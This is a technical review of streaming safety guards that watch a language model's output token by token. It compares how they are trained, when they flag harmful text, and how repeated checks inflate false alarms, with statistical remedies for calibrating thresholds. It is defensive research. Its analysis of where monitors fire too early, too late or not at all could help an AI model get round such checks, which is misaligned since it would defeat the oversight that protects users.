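Which continuations count as "likely" depends on the models that write them. When Kavumba and colleagues used only continuations from Llama 3 8B, the trained guard flagged 93.8% of harmful responses on time, with a false-positive rate of 5.2% on XSTest-Resp. With continuations from Qwen2.5 7B alone, the figures were 85.9% and 4.4%. A chat model that often refuses partway through would produce fewer harmful endings than either set of targets implies, so a guard trained on continuations from a more compliant model could stop many responses that were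 about to become refusals.

The training data also leave out harmless prompts that lead to harmful responses, such as the question about buying a tiger that led to advice on stealing one. Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations only for harmful prompts, because all the harmful responses in their data came from such prompts.

Both training methods also use versions of Qwen3Guard to judge the completed texts. If Qwen3Guard misclassifies safety advice as instructions, the error can enter a boundary label or a forecast, and sampling more continuations will not remove it.

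### What changing the forecast target does

Kavumba and colleagues also trained versions of StreamGuard with the highest or lowest of the 16 scores as the label instead of the average. They kept the rest of the training the same, so the results show fairly directly how the choice of label affects early detection and false alarms.

| Target | On time | Late | Missed | False-positive rate on XSTest-Resp |
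|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average score | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Here a flag is "on time" if the guard raised it by the end of the sentence annotators marked as the first unsafe one. The first three columns of figures come from harmful responses in Qwen's test set, and the false-positive rates come from harmless responses in XSTest-Resp.

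Using the highest score makes the guard flag more prefixes, because one harmful continuation is enough to mark a prefix as dangerous. If each continuation had a 5% chance of being harmful, at least one of 16 would be harmful about 56% of the time. Using the lowest score makes the guard flag fewer prefixes, because one harmless continuation is enough to mark a prefix as safe. If each continuation had a 90% chance of being harmful, all 16 would be harmful only about 19% of the time.

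Switching from the average to the highest score raised on-time detection by 2.5 percentage points and false positives by 2.3 points. Switching from the average to the lowest score lowered on-time detection by about 10 points and false positives by only 0.4 points. In a set as small as XSTest-Resp, 0.4 points is one or two responses, so using the lowest score may have had no real benefit.

The experiment does not show that one target makes a better guard at every threshold. An operator who lowered the threshold of the average-score version might get much the same result as with the highest-score version. Kavumba and colleagues describe the effect as a change of operating point. They preferred the average partly because it gave the best F1 on a wider set of response benchmarks, 81.9 against 79.0 for the highest score and 80.9 for the lowest.

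Comparing StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream gives weaker evidence about forecasts and boundaries. At 8B, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of harmful responses on time, against 89.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode, and their false-positive rates were almost the same. But StreamGuard's 3B version flagged only slightly more harmful responses on time than Qwen's 4B version (92.4% against 91.0%), and its false-positive rate was higher (6.0% against 4.9%). The guards also have different base models and training data, and either could account for the differences.

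### Cheaper ways to label tokens

Sampling many continuations of every prefix takes a lot of computation. Three other research teams found ways to label tokens with less, and each made its own assumption about where harm begins.

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) had a language model label each sentence of a response as harmful or harmless. They then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful and all other words as harmless. Their dataset, FineHarm, has about 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses. In harmful responses to harmful prompts, 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words are labeled harmful. The researchers acknowledge that this method can miss harm that depends on context.

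FineHarm also leaves out many difficult cases. The researchers kept a harmless response only if every sentence in it was harmless too, so they could have excluded an answer that quoted a harmful slogan and then condemned it. They collected 29,564 harmless responses, and the final dataset contains 16,245. If this filter accounts for the whole difference, it removed 45% of the harmless responses. The removed responses are likely to include the ones on which a streaming guard would raise false alarms.

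Their guard, the Streaming Content Monitor, is trained on both the token labels and the label of the complete response. The response label is meant to make each token's score reflect what may come next. In one example, a response says that poaching is illegal and damaging, then continues with "However" and a guide for would-be poachers. Li, Sheng and colleagues report that the guard responds to such transition words, which are harmless in themselves.

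On FineHarm's test data, the 7B version of the monitor detected 97.2% of harmful responses and flagged 2.3% of harmless ones. It stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average. An ordinary classifier of the same size, trained only on complete responses, flagged 6.7% of the harmless responses when it read them whole and 36.8% when it checked them as they grew. The rate rose partly because incomplete responses were unfamiliar to the classifier and partly because it checked each response repeatedly. The monitor's rate may not be as low in a live service, because FineHarm excludes some kinds of harmless response.

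Alibaba's Kelp, a small module that reads the chat model's internal states, needs no labels for individual tokens. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a harmful response starts out harmless and, once it becomes harmful, stays that way. Training treats the first ten tokens of every response as safe and gives the last ten the label of the whole response. For the tokens in between, it penalizes sudden changes in the score and drops in the predicted risk.

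The harmless-then-harmful rule gives the wrong label when a response is harmful from its first word, but it can help a guard that would otherwise learn only from the end of a response. On responses to prompts from the WildGuard dataset, Kelp's design trained only on the last token had an F1 of 0.84 when judged by its final score, but 0.51 when a flag on any token counted. Training with the rule raised the any-flag F1 to 0.83 and left the final-score F1 almost unchanged. Adding the rule to a simpler design raised the final-score F1 from 0.24 to 0.67 but lowered the any-flag F1 from 0.50 to 0.41, so the rule alone does not explain how well Kelp did when any flag counted.

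Li, Wu and colleagues built StreamGuardBench, which is unrelated to StreamGuard, to test Kelp. It contains 268,000 prompts and responses from ten open models, so researchers can test a guard on text from the model it is meant to protect. Because the labels cover whole responses, researchers can use the benchmark to check whether a guard flagged a harmless response at some point, but not whether it flagged a harmful one at the right moment.

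*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) first gives every token the label of the text it belongs to. This marks many harmless words as unsafe, so training gradually adjusts the labels. The method keeps a typical internal state for safe tokens and another for unsafe ones, and moves each token's label towards the class whose typical state is closer to the token's own.

ShieldHead reached an F1 of 84.7% and an accuracy of 78.0% on 2,694 tokens from 30 exchanges, 15 of them safe, that two people had labelled by hand. Because 1,745 of the tokens were unsafe, flagging every token would already give an F1 of about 79%. The published figures imply that ShieldHead detected about 94% of the unsafe tokens and flagged about half of the safe ones.

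If a guard makes so many errors on single tokens, stopping each response at its first flag will stop most harmless answers. Li, Wu and colleagues got results consistent with this when they trained their own copy of ShieldHead. Its F1 on the WildGuard prompts was 0.59 when judged by its final score and 0.33 when any flagged token counted as a flag on the response. In a related test, about 16.5% of the unguarded model's responses were harmful. At that rate, flagging every response would give an F1 of about 0.28.

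### Measuring when harm begins

To test how soon Qwen3Guard-Stream reacts, the Qwen team asked annotators to mark the first sentence where a response became unsafe or controversial. The team discarded responses with inconsistent annotations, leaving 813 ordinary responses and 569 with a reasoning trace. This probably removed many of the responses with no clear point where they became unsafe or controversial, so the test is likely easier than real traffic.

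On the ordinary responses, the first flagged token fell inside the marked sentence in nearly 86% of cases. Detection was harder on reasoning traces. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives a detection rate of about 66.8% within the first 128 tokens and attributes the difficulty to the traces' informal, unstructured style.

Kavumba and colleagues used the same 813 responses but changed the measure. A flag counts as on time if it comes at or before the end of the marked sentence, even if it comes in an earlier sentence. They chose the end of the sentence because an unsafe sentence often begins with neutral words, and nobody had marked the exact token at which it turned unsafe.

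This measure cannot show whether a guard flags too much. All 813 responses are unsafe, so every flag is correct by the finished-response definition and precision is always 100%. A guard that flagged every response at its first token would score 100% on time with no misses. One version of StreamGuard with 0.3 billion parameters flagged 91.3% of these responses on time and missed 4.8%, much like the 8B version, but it flagged 11.6% of the harmless responses in XSTest-Resp, compared with 4.5% for the 8B version.

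The marked sentence is also the first one in 91% of the test responses, so a guard could fire too early, during a harmless opening sentence, in at most 9% of them. Neither measure provides much evidence about such early flags, although Qwen's would count them as wrong.

Another common measure is the share of the response that a guard reads before it flags, but this doesn't show where the harmful content begins. The Streaming Content Monitor stopped responses after 18% of their tokens on average, which is token 90 in a 500-token response. A flag there would be late if the harmful instructions began at token 20 and early if they began at token 200.

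### The dispute over early flags

In March 2026, *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a test that could detect early flags. It used 300 responses in which the unsafe passages were easy to locate. People marked the tokens that contained explicitly risky content, and the first marked token counted as the onset. The test then recorded where each of three guards first flagged the response. Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B and the 7B Streaming Content Monitor both tended to flag responses before the onset.

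The third guard was Fang and colleagues' own, NExT-Guard, whose flags followed the marked onsets more closely. It needs no training on token labels. They applied a sparse autoencoder to an existing guard for complete responses, separating the guard's internal state into many features, each active on only a few tokens. They then picked the features that best distinguished unsafe samples from safe ones, typically 32. NExT-Guard adds up the activity of these features at each token, giving more weight to the more informative ones, and flags the response when the total passes a threshold.

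Fang and colleagues call the other guards' early flags premature and attribute them to keywords. By this explanation, a guard trained on token labels learns to react to words like "bleach" and "gas" wherever they appear. If so, such a guard would also stop safety advice that uses the same words.

Under the forecast definition, the guard is meant to raise some of these flags. Kavumba and colleagues want a high score for any prefix that reliably leads to harm, even before the text breaks the policy. Li, Sheng and colleagues also aim to catch harmful responses as early as possible, so an early flag from the Streaming Content Monitor is not necessarily a mistake by their standard. In the poaching example, stopping at "However" would be early under the boundary definition but sensible as a forecast.

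Early flags from Qwen3Guard-Stream are harder to defend in this way. To keep unsafe labels from falling before the response becomes unsafe, its training includes a judge that is given only the prefix. By that standard, its early flags are errors, unless Fang and colleagues' annotators placed the onset later than the judge would have. They may have, because they marked only explicit content, while the judge could label a prefix unsafe for what it implied.

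The published results do not show which explanation is right. Fang and colleagues report the distribution of flag positions for each guard, not the distance between flag and onset in each response. A guard that fired far too early on half the responses and far too late on the other half could still produce a distribution much like the annotators'. All the responses also appear to contain unsafe passages, so the test does not show whether the guards that fired early also stopped harmless answers. The paper gives several examples of premature flags, but these cannot show how common the problem is.

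NExT-Guard's higher F1 scores are also inconclusive, because its lead comes from one benchmark. It averages 84.3 across three response benchmarks, against 77.0 for the next best streaming guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B. NExT-Guard is far ahead on SafeRLHF (88.8 against 63.7), but behind on BeaverTails (81.2 against 84.6) and about level on Aegis 2.0 (82.9 against 82.7).

### Data that could decide it

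A better test would be to take each prefix at which a guard fired before the marked onset, have the protected chat model continue it 20 times, and ask people to label whether each continuation is harmful. If 90% of the continuations were harmful, the guard was predicting harm well. If only 20% were, it was probably reacting to words that sounded dangerous. Testing 300 prefixes would require labelling 6,000 continuations.

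The test would also need harmless responses that begin like harmful ones. For example, the sentence about bleach and ammonia could begin either a warning or a set of instructions. Without such pairs, a guard can do better on timing just by flagging every response sooner.

Changing the prompt while keeping the response's opening fixed would help show whether a guard is forecasting harm or reacting to keywords. The same opening is more likely to lead to harm after a request for help with gassing a room than after a question about safe cleaning, so a guard that forecasts should give it a lower score after the cleaning question. If the score stays the same, the guard is probably responding to the words alone.

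Researchers could compare the definitions directly by training two copies of one base model on the same sampled continuations, one with boundary labels and the other with average scores. They could then set both guards to the same streaming false-positive rate and compare how much harmful text each lets through. The comparison between StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream does not isolate the effect of the definitions, because the two guards differ in much more than their labels.

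How the operator displays text would still affect how useful an early flag is. If a service holds each sentence until the guard has checked it, a guard that waits for the boundary can stop the harmful sentence before the user sees any of it. Flagging one sentence earlier saves a little computation but may stop an answer that would have turned out harmless. If the service shows text immediately, an early flag can keep harmful words off the screen. This helps most when the guard is slow. The guards that Kavumba and colleagues timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less than their chat models took to write a token, so even a flag at the boundary would usually come before the next token appeared.

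## Why repeated checks raise the false-alarm rate

A guard that reads a finished response has one chance to flag it by mistake. A streaming guard may check the same response dozens of times, and if the service stops at the first flag, one wrong verdict ends a harmless answer. The streaming false-positive rate counts a harmless response as a false alarm if the guard flags it at any point, so it is usually higher than the rate for one check.

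Let *a* be the probability that one check wrongly flags a harmless response. If the checks are independent, the probability that all *n* of them pass the response is (1 − *a*)ⁿ, so

streaming false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

The table applies this to a harmless answer of 160 tokens, with a false-positive rate of 0.5% at each check.

| How often the guard checks | Number of checks | Chance of a false alarm |
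|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1 | 0.5% |
| Every 40 tokens | 4 | 2.0% |
| Every 10 tokens | 16 | 7.7% |
| Every token | 160 | 55% |

To keep the streaming false-alarm rate at 5%, an operator would need a false-alarm rate per check of about 0.32% with 16 checks and 0.032% with 160. To keep the streaming rate at 0.1%, a guard that judged every token could wrongly flag only about one token in 160,000.

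Longer responses give a guard more chances to make a mistake. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors for a different failure, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. The baseline monitor flagged tokens at random, at a rate set to flag about 5% of normal responses, or only about one token in 10,000. The same monitor flagged 29% to 35% of the repetitive responses, only because those ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens.

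A harmless answer of that length would run the same risk. If a service's typical answers are much longer than those in a benchmark, its streaming false-positive rate could be much higher than the benchmark's published rate, even if the guard is just as accurate at each check.

### Overlapping checks

Successive checks of one response are not independent, because each prefix contains the whole of the previous one. Once the words "toxic gas" appear in an answer about household cleaners, every later prefix contains them too. A guard that reacts to those words might flag five prefixes in a row, but the user loses only one answer.

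However the errors are related, the streaming rate has two limits:

largest single-check rate ≤ streaming false-positive rate ≤ sum of the single-check rates.

Suppose a guard checks each of 1,000 harmless responses 16 times, without stopping at a flag, and wrongly flags five responses at each check. That makes 80 false flags. If they all fall on the same five responses, the streaming rate is 0.5%. If they fall on 80 different responses, it is 8%. In general,

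streaming false-positive rate = sum of the single-check rates / *m*,

where *m* is the average number of false flags on each response that has any. If *m* is 4, the 80 flags fall on 20 responses and the rate is 2%. The independent case gives 7.7%, close to the upper limit, because independent errors rarely fall on the same response twice.

Clinical trials have the same problem. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated how this chance grows if researchers repeat the test as results come in and stop at the first significant one. It is about 14% with five tests and 19% with ten. These figures are lower than the 23% and 40% that independent tests would give, because each test reuses the data from earlier patients, much as each prefix reuses the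 earlier text.

If a guard rereads the whole response so far at each check, its last check covers the complete response. At a given threshold, its false-positive rate therefore cannot be lower than if it checked only the complete response. Its detection rate cannot be lower either, since the extra checks give it more chances to catch harmful text. Repeated checking thus has some of the same effect as lowering the threshold, so a fair comparison between a streaming guard and an ordinary one would set their thresholds to give the same overall false-positive rate.

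### Streaming false positives on five benchmarks

*SentGuard* compared eight guards in June 2026 and shows how high the streaming false-positive rate can become. It revealed each response piece by piece and ran each guard on all the text so far. It measured that rate for each guard, along with the share of harmful responses the guard caught within the first one, two, four and six pieces.

The paper calls these pieces sentences, but its software also splits text at commas and decimal points, so the average response had 16 pieces of about ten tokens each. "Within two sentences" can therefore mean before the end of the first real sentence.

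Other researchers built four of the benchmarks: BeaverTails, SafeRLHF, XSTest (the set of model responses) and WildGuardTest. The SentGuard team built the fifth, StreamSafe. Its test set has 683 harmless and 517 harmful responses, and includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer. The table shows StreamSafe separately from the average of the other four.

| Guard | Streaming false positives, StreamSafe | Streaming false positives, other four | Harmful responses caught within two pieces, other four |
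|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | about 4.8% | 8.1% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 12.6% | 8.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, generative | 45.4% | 11.8% | 84.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 45.2% | 16.6% | 84.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.4% | 13.8% | 73.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 27.1% | 7.7% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4% | 20.5% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.8% | 8.8% | 62.2% |

SentGuard's figure for StreamSafe follows from its published average of 7.41% across all five benchmarks. On the same benchmarks, SentGuard catches an average of 90.5% of harmful responses within two pieces.

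The generative version of Qwen3Guard flagged 310 of the 683 harmless StreamSafe responses (45.4%) at some point, compared with 19 of the 368 in XSTest (5.2%). It still classified complete StreamSafe responses well, with an F1 of 95.3. WildGuard scored 95.4 and Llama Guard 3 scored 91.8.

*SentGuard* does not give false-positive rates for complete responses in its main results, but the F1 scores set an upper limit on them. For a given F1, false alarms are highest if the guard misses nothing. If the generative Qwen guard caught all 517 harmful responses, its F1 of 95.3 would mean about 51 false alarms, or 7.5% of the harmless responses. Checking the text as it grew therefore raised the guard's false-positive rate at least sixfold, to 45.4%. By the same calculation, the rate rose at least sixfold for WildGuard and at least fourfold for Llama Guard 3.

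False alarms also increase on XSTest, which the SentGuard team did not build. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 90.4 on complete responses, which means it raised at most 16 false alarms, but it raised 56 in streaming. WildGuard's false alarms rose from at most 8 to 21, and the generative Qwen guard's rose from at most 13 to 19.

SentGuard's results look strongest on StreamSafe, where it had the advantage of training on data from the same source. Compared with SentGuard on the other four benchmarks, Llama Guard 4 had a slightly lower streaming false-positive rate, and Qwen3Guard-Stream had about the same rate. SentGuard still caught more harmful responses within two pieces than any other guard. But each guard ran at a single setting, and SentGuard's counted its "uncertain" label as unsafe, so the table cannot show which guard has the best ROC curve.

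An average false-alarm rate of 7.41% is also high for a live service. If a service produced a million responses and 1,000 of them were harmful, it would stop about 74,000 harmless ones at that rate. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify than these benchmarks, so the actual number could be much lower.

### Repetition or unfamiliar text

Streaming could raise the false-positive rate in two ways. The guard checks each response repeatedly, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. It also has to judge fragments, whereas most guards are trained on complete responses. The published comparison does not separate these two effects, but some of its figures suggest that the unfamiliar text contributes a good deal.

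Qwen3Guard-Stream had a false-positive rate of 12.6% on the StreamSafe responses, compared with 45.4% for the generative version. It checked the responses at least as often, so the number of checks cannot explain its lower rate. Training on partial responses might explain it, although the streaming version may also have benefited from a rule that requires two flags in a row.

Response lengths support the same conclusion. On StreamSafe, SentGuard's early stops saved an average of 164 tokens per harmful response after it had read 9% of the text, so those responses had roughly 180 tokens. A similar calculation gives about 470 tokens for WildGuardTest. If harmless responses in each set are about as long as harmful ones, the generative Qwen guard made far more checks per harmless response on WildGuardTest than on StreamSafe, yet it flagged only 7.9% of the harmless WildGuardTest responses. A possible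 reason for the difference is that a StreamSafe response can begin with reasoning about a harmful request, which may look dangerous until the model refuses.

The increase that Li, Sheng and colleagues found when their ordinary classifier checked growing text also combines the effects of partial text and repeated checks. Researchers could separate the two by recording the guard's verdict at every prefix, then calculating the false-positive rate on complete responses, the highest rate at any single position, and the streaming rate. If these were 7%, 30% and 45%, partial text would account for 23 points of the increase and repeated checks for the other 15. The SentGuard team ran each guard on every prefix of the harmless responses, so it may already have the data.

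Reducing the number of checks helps less if the guard misreads most fragments of a response. Fang and colleagues attribute the early flags of some streaming guards to individual keywords. If they are right, false flags would cluster on responses that contain those words, and a guard would probably flag such a response even if it checked only a few times.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to check less often. In the example of a 160-token answer, going from 16 checks to four cuts the false-alarm rate from 7.7% to 2.0% if the errors are independent. But if a harmful passage began at token 41, the next check would come at token 80 instead of token 50. Checking less often also cannot remove a false alarm that lasts to the end of the response, since the last check would still raise it.

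Another option is to wait for a second flag in a row, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls this rule "debouncing", a term from electronics for ignoring the brief false signals a switch makes when pressed.

If errors are independent and each check has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the chance that two consecutive checks both raise a false flag is 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%. A harmless response with 160 checks has 159 such pairs, so its chance of a false alarm is about 0.4% if the service stops only after two consecutive flags, compared with 55% if it stops at the first.

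Correlated errors make the rule much less useful. Suppose each check still has a 0.5% false-positive rate, but after one false flag, the next check has an 80% chance of raising a false flag too.

| Errors over 160 checks | Stop at the first flag | Stop at two flags in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 55% | 0.4% |
| 80% chance that a false flag repeats | 15% | 12% |

Clustered errors lower the starting false-alarm rate from 55% to 15%, because many false flags fall on the same response. But most of those flags come in runs of two or more, so a second false flag usually confirms the first. Such clustering is likely when a guard judges every token, because neighbouring tokens share almost all their context.

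Debouncing delays each correct flag by one check and misses harmful passages that the guard flags only once. If the guard first flags a passage at its last check, no later check can confirm the flag. An operator could accept a single flag at the last check, but this would bring back some of the false alarms that debouncing was meant to remove.

Smoothing replaces each score with the average of the last few, so one unusually high score is less likely to cross the threshold. If the scores vary independently, averaging five of them reduces their standard deviation by 55%. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only about 8%. The formula, where *k* is the number of scores and *r* the correlation, is

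standard deviation of the average = standard deviation of one score × √((1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*).

Smoothing also makes the guard slower to react. Suppose a guard scores harmless text at 0.1 and harmful text at 0.9, with a threshold of 0.5. An average over five checks crosses the threshold only at the third harmful check. If the guard checks every ten tokens, smoothing delays the flag by 20 tokens. A harmful passage that affects only two checks would never trigger a flag.

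An operator can also use a higher threshold for early prefixes, which contain less context. To set the thresholds, the operator can choose a total false-positive rate and divide it among the checks. For a total of 5% over 16 checks, the operator could allow 0.1% at each of the first eight and 0.525% at each of the last eight. The streaming false-positive rate cannot exceed the sum of the per-check rates, so the 5% limit holds however the errors are correlated. Some clinical trials use a similar method, with a much stricter standard of evidence at the first analyses than at the last.

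But a strict early threshold would delay or miss many correct flags, because harmful responses often become harmful early. In the Qwen team's timing test, the first sentence was already unsafe in 91% of the responses. The operator also doesn't know in advance how many checks a response will need. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025), which concerns when a model has written enough to answer a question, divides its error allowance into an endless series with a finite sum. For example, if check number *t* gets 5%/(*t*(*t* + 1)), the total never exceeds 5%. But this series gives the first check 2.5% and the 160th about 0.0002%, so it allows the most false alarms when the guard has the least context.

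Training on partial responses could reduce errors at each check without delaying correct flags. For each harmless response, SentGuard's training data includes the complete text and one prefix from its first half, no more than six pieces long. Prefixes of harmful responses are labelled safe if they end before the first unsafe evidence and unsafe if they end after it. This teaches the guard that an incomplete answer can be harmless, but the data has no prefixes that end in the middle of long harmless answers.

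Training on prefixes increased the share of harmful responses that SentGuard caught within two pieces from 61.3% to 88.7% on WildGuardTest and from 66.9% to 89.8% on StreamSafe. *SentGuard* argues that the training did more than change the threshold, because the gains continue at later prefixes. But a lower threshold could also increase detection at every prefix. The comparison gives no false-positive rates, so it shows that the guard flagged harmful responses sooner but not that the training reduced false alarms.

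### Tests designed for repeated looks

Statisticians have methods for checking data repeatedly without accumulating false alarms. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well two hypotheses explain the data so far. For a response, the ratio after *t* checks would be

*M*ₜ = probability of the scores so far if the response is harmful / probability of the same scores if it is harmless.

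The test starts the ratio at 1 and updates it with each new observation. It returns "harmful" if the ratio rises above an upper limit and "harmless" if it falls below a lower one. A streaming guard would use only the upper limit, because a response that looks harmless so far can still become harmful.

Ville's inequality shows how to choose that limit. If the response is harmless, *M* behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game: whatever its value now, its average value after the next check is the same. Suppose the service stops a response when *M* first reaches 1/*α*. Since *M* started at 1, its average at the end cannot be more than 1. If more than a share *α* of harmless responses reached 1/*α*, they alone would push the average above 1. Therefore,

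probability that *M* ever reaches 1/*α*, if the response is harmless ≤ *α*.

The limit is 20 for a false-positive rate of at most 5%, and 1,000 for a rate of at most 0.1%. It does not depend on the number of checks, so the operator can check after every token without exceeding the chosen rate. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) calls such a monitor *α*-valid, meaning its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most *α*.

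The method suits problems where both probabilities are known. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) applies it to watermarks, statistical patterns that developers put into a model's text so that software can recognize it later. With exact formulas for both probabilities, a limit of 20 keeps false alarms at or below 5%. In simulations of up to 700 tokens, one approximate version had a false-alarm rate of only 0.74%, though a test this cautious may miss watermarks that a less strict one would catch.

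An operator cannot use guard scores directly in such a test. Suppose a guard gives a harmless answer a score of 0.8 at three checks in a row because it contains the words "toxic gas". If the operator treated each score as new evidence with odds of 4 to 1, multiplying the odds would give 64, well above the limit of 20. But the guard reacted to the same two words each time, so the later scores added little or no evidence. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* identifies the wider problem that generated text has complex dependencies and unknown distributions.

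Wald's test would work if the operator could estimate the probability of the whole series of scores. A method called e-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this indirectly. For each check, it trains a classifier to estimate the probability *p* that the final response will be bad, given all the scores so far. With *b* as the share of bad responses in the calibration data, Bayes' rule gives

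*M*ₜ = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)/*b*.

If 10% of the calibration responses are bad and the classifier estimates a 70% probability that the response is bad at the third check, *M* is 2.33 × 9, or 21, which is enough to flag the response with a 5% false-positive limit. With a base rate of 0.1% and a false-positive limit of 0.1%, *M* reaches 1,000 when the estimated probability is about 50%. An accurate forecast would therefore need no other correction for repeated checks.

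The guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of e-valuator in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. In one experiment, on maths solutions by Mistral-7B, the version that relies on Ville's inequality exceeded its false-alarm limit at both 5% and 10%. The other version, which sets its alarm threshold from the highest values of *M* on a separate set of good responses, stayed within its false-alarm limit.

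Change detection is a related approach for processes that begin normally and then go wrong. A common version, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, adds up evidence of a change and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, so a long safe opening to a response does not cancel out later evidence of harm. But its usual guarantee covers the average time between false alarms, not the share of harmless responses flagged at any point. Using the test also requires knowing how scores are distributed before and after the change.

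### A threshold based on each response's highest score

An operator can avoid modelling the scores by treating each complete response as one item. The guard flags a response at some point if its highest score is above the threshold, so the operator needs to know only how high the scores of harmless responses go:

1. Collect harmless responses that resemble the service's traffic.
2. Run the guard on each one exactly as it would run in service, with the same checks but without stopping at a flag.
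3. Record the highest score that each response reaches.
4. Set the threshold so that the share of highest scores above it is within the target.

It doesn't matter whether a response's errors are independent or clustered, because each response contributes only one number. If the service smooths its scores, the operator records the highest smoothed score. If it waits for two flags in a row, the operator takes the lower score from each pair of consecutive scores and records the highest of those.

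A sample cannot match the traffic perfectly, so the target needs a small correction. In the version that Schirmer and colleagues use, called conformal risk control, an operator with *n* harmless responses can let *k* of them exceed the threshold as long as

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ target false-positive rate.

For a target of 0.1%, even *k* = 0 requires *n* to be at least 999. With 999 responses, the threshold is the highest score among them. If the next harmless response comes from the same population, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so its chance of scoring highest is one in 1,000. With 9,999 responses, the operator could let nine exceed the threshold.

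This guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one. With 999 responses, the chance that the true rate is above 0.1% is 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. By the rule of three, an operator needs about 3,000 harmless responses, none scoring above the threshold, to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%. Schirmer and colleagues also test a version with this stronger kind of guarantee, which generally needs more data and detects less.

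Both versions were compared with e-valuator on two sets of harmful text. One was FineHarm, scored by a small version of the Streaming Content Monitor. The other was a set of conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, with Llama Guard scoring each turn. All the methods kept false alarms within their limits on both sets. The simple thresholds detected the most harmful responses on FineHarm, while the second version of e-valuator detected the most in the conversations.

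The quality of the guard mattered more than the choice of method. Detection was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the monitor had trained on similar data, but stayed below 80% with Llama Guard. The simple thresholds also flagged harmful responses earlier, but this measure covers only the responses that each method caught, so catching additional difficult cases late in the text raises a method's average delay.

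A strict limit on false alarms can mainly delay detection. In the study of repetitive text, De Negri and colleagues also set thresholds by the share of normal responses that ever triggered an alarm. With a 5% limit, their simplest probe on Llama-3.1-8B raised its first alarm before the repetition began in more than half of the cases it detected. With a 1% limit, it did so in only 18%, although it still detected 97% of the failures at some point. The overall detection rate does not show that most of these alarms came late.

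The result also depends on whether the calibration responses resemble live traffic. On new responses from the same sources, the probes had false-alarm rates of 0.9% to 1.5% under the 1% limit. On prompts from sources that De Negri and colleagues had left out, the rates were only 0.1% to 0.8% under a 5% limit, but the Llama probe's share of early warnings fell from 60% to 20%. On other traffic, the mismatch could raise the false-alarm rate well above the limit.

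A threshold calibrated for one model guarantees nothing about its replacement, as *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) points out in its study of services that answer questions from retrieved documents. A new chat model might write longer answers or discuss risks in more detail, and either change could raise the highest scores of harmless responses. The operator would have to run the guard on the new model's responses and set the threshold again.

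Wrong labels can ruin the calibration. If 1% of the 999 responses labeled harmless are actually harmful, the threshold has to be at least as high as the highest score among those roughly ten responses. A new harmful response would have only about a one in eleven chance of scoring higher than all ten, so the guard would miss at least 90% of harmful responses on average. Before using the threshold, the operator should have people read the highest-scoring responses in the set, because a few of them determine it.

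The sample also has to include responses that the current guard would stop. If the operator collects only answers that users received in full, none will score above the old threshold. The new threshold will then be no higher than the old one, and it will appear to meet the target however many harmless answers the guard has been stopping. The operator can instead have the chat model finish a random sample of responses out of the user's sight, whatever the guard's verdict, and calibrate on those.

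## Whether a false alarm costs more when the user sees the interruption

The streaming false-positive rate counts every wrongly stopped answer equally, whether the flag comes at the second token or the last. But stopping an answer midway may be worse for the user than refusing before it starts. If so, a guard that visibly interrupts answers should arguably run at a lower false-positive rate than one that blocks them before the user sees anything.

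The argument has four premises:

1. By the time the guard stops the answer, the user has begun to read it and may be relying on it.
2. A stop partway through is more noticeable than a refusal at the start, and harder to explain.
3. The stop leaves a fragment that may be useless, such as half a program, and someone has paid for the tokens in it.
4. The service cannot correct the mistake without the user noticing.

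None of the studies cited here makes this argument in full or tests its conclusion. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images whose streaming threshold reflects the opposite priority. The researchers chose the threshold to catch harm early, and the guard stopped 95.0% of the harmful answers they gave it one sentence at a time. They describe a stricter setting, which gives up some detection to keep false alarms low, as a separate option.

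### What the user has read by then

In the earlier example of the 300-token answer about household cleaners, a service that shows text immediately has 154 tokens on the screen when the flag comes at 3.85 seconds. At four words a second, the user has read about 15 words. Someone following first-aid steps as they appeared might already be acting on them, but most users would have barely started reading.

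A flag within the first 20 tokens comes after about half a second, when the user has read two words, so it would look much like a refusal at the start. In a 2,000-token answer, a flag at token 1,800 comes after 45 seconds, when the user has read about 180 words and has had time to begin using the answer.

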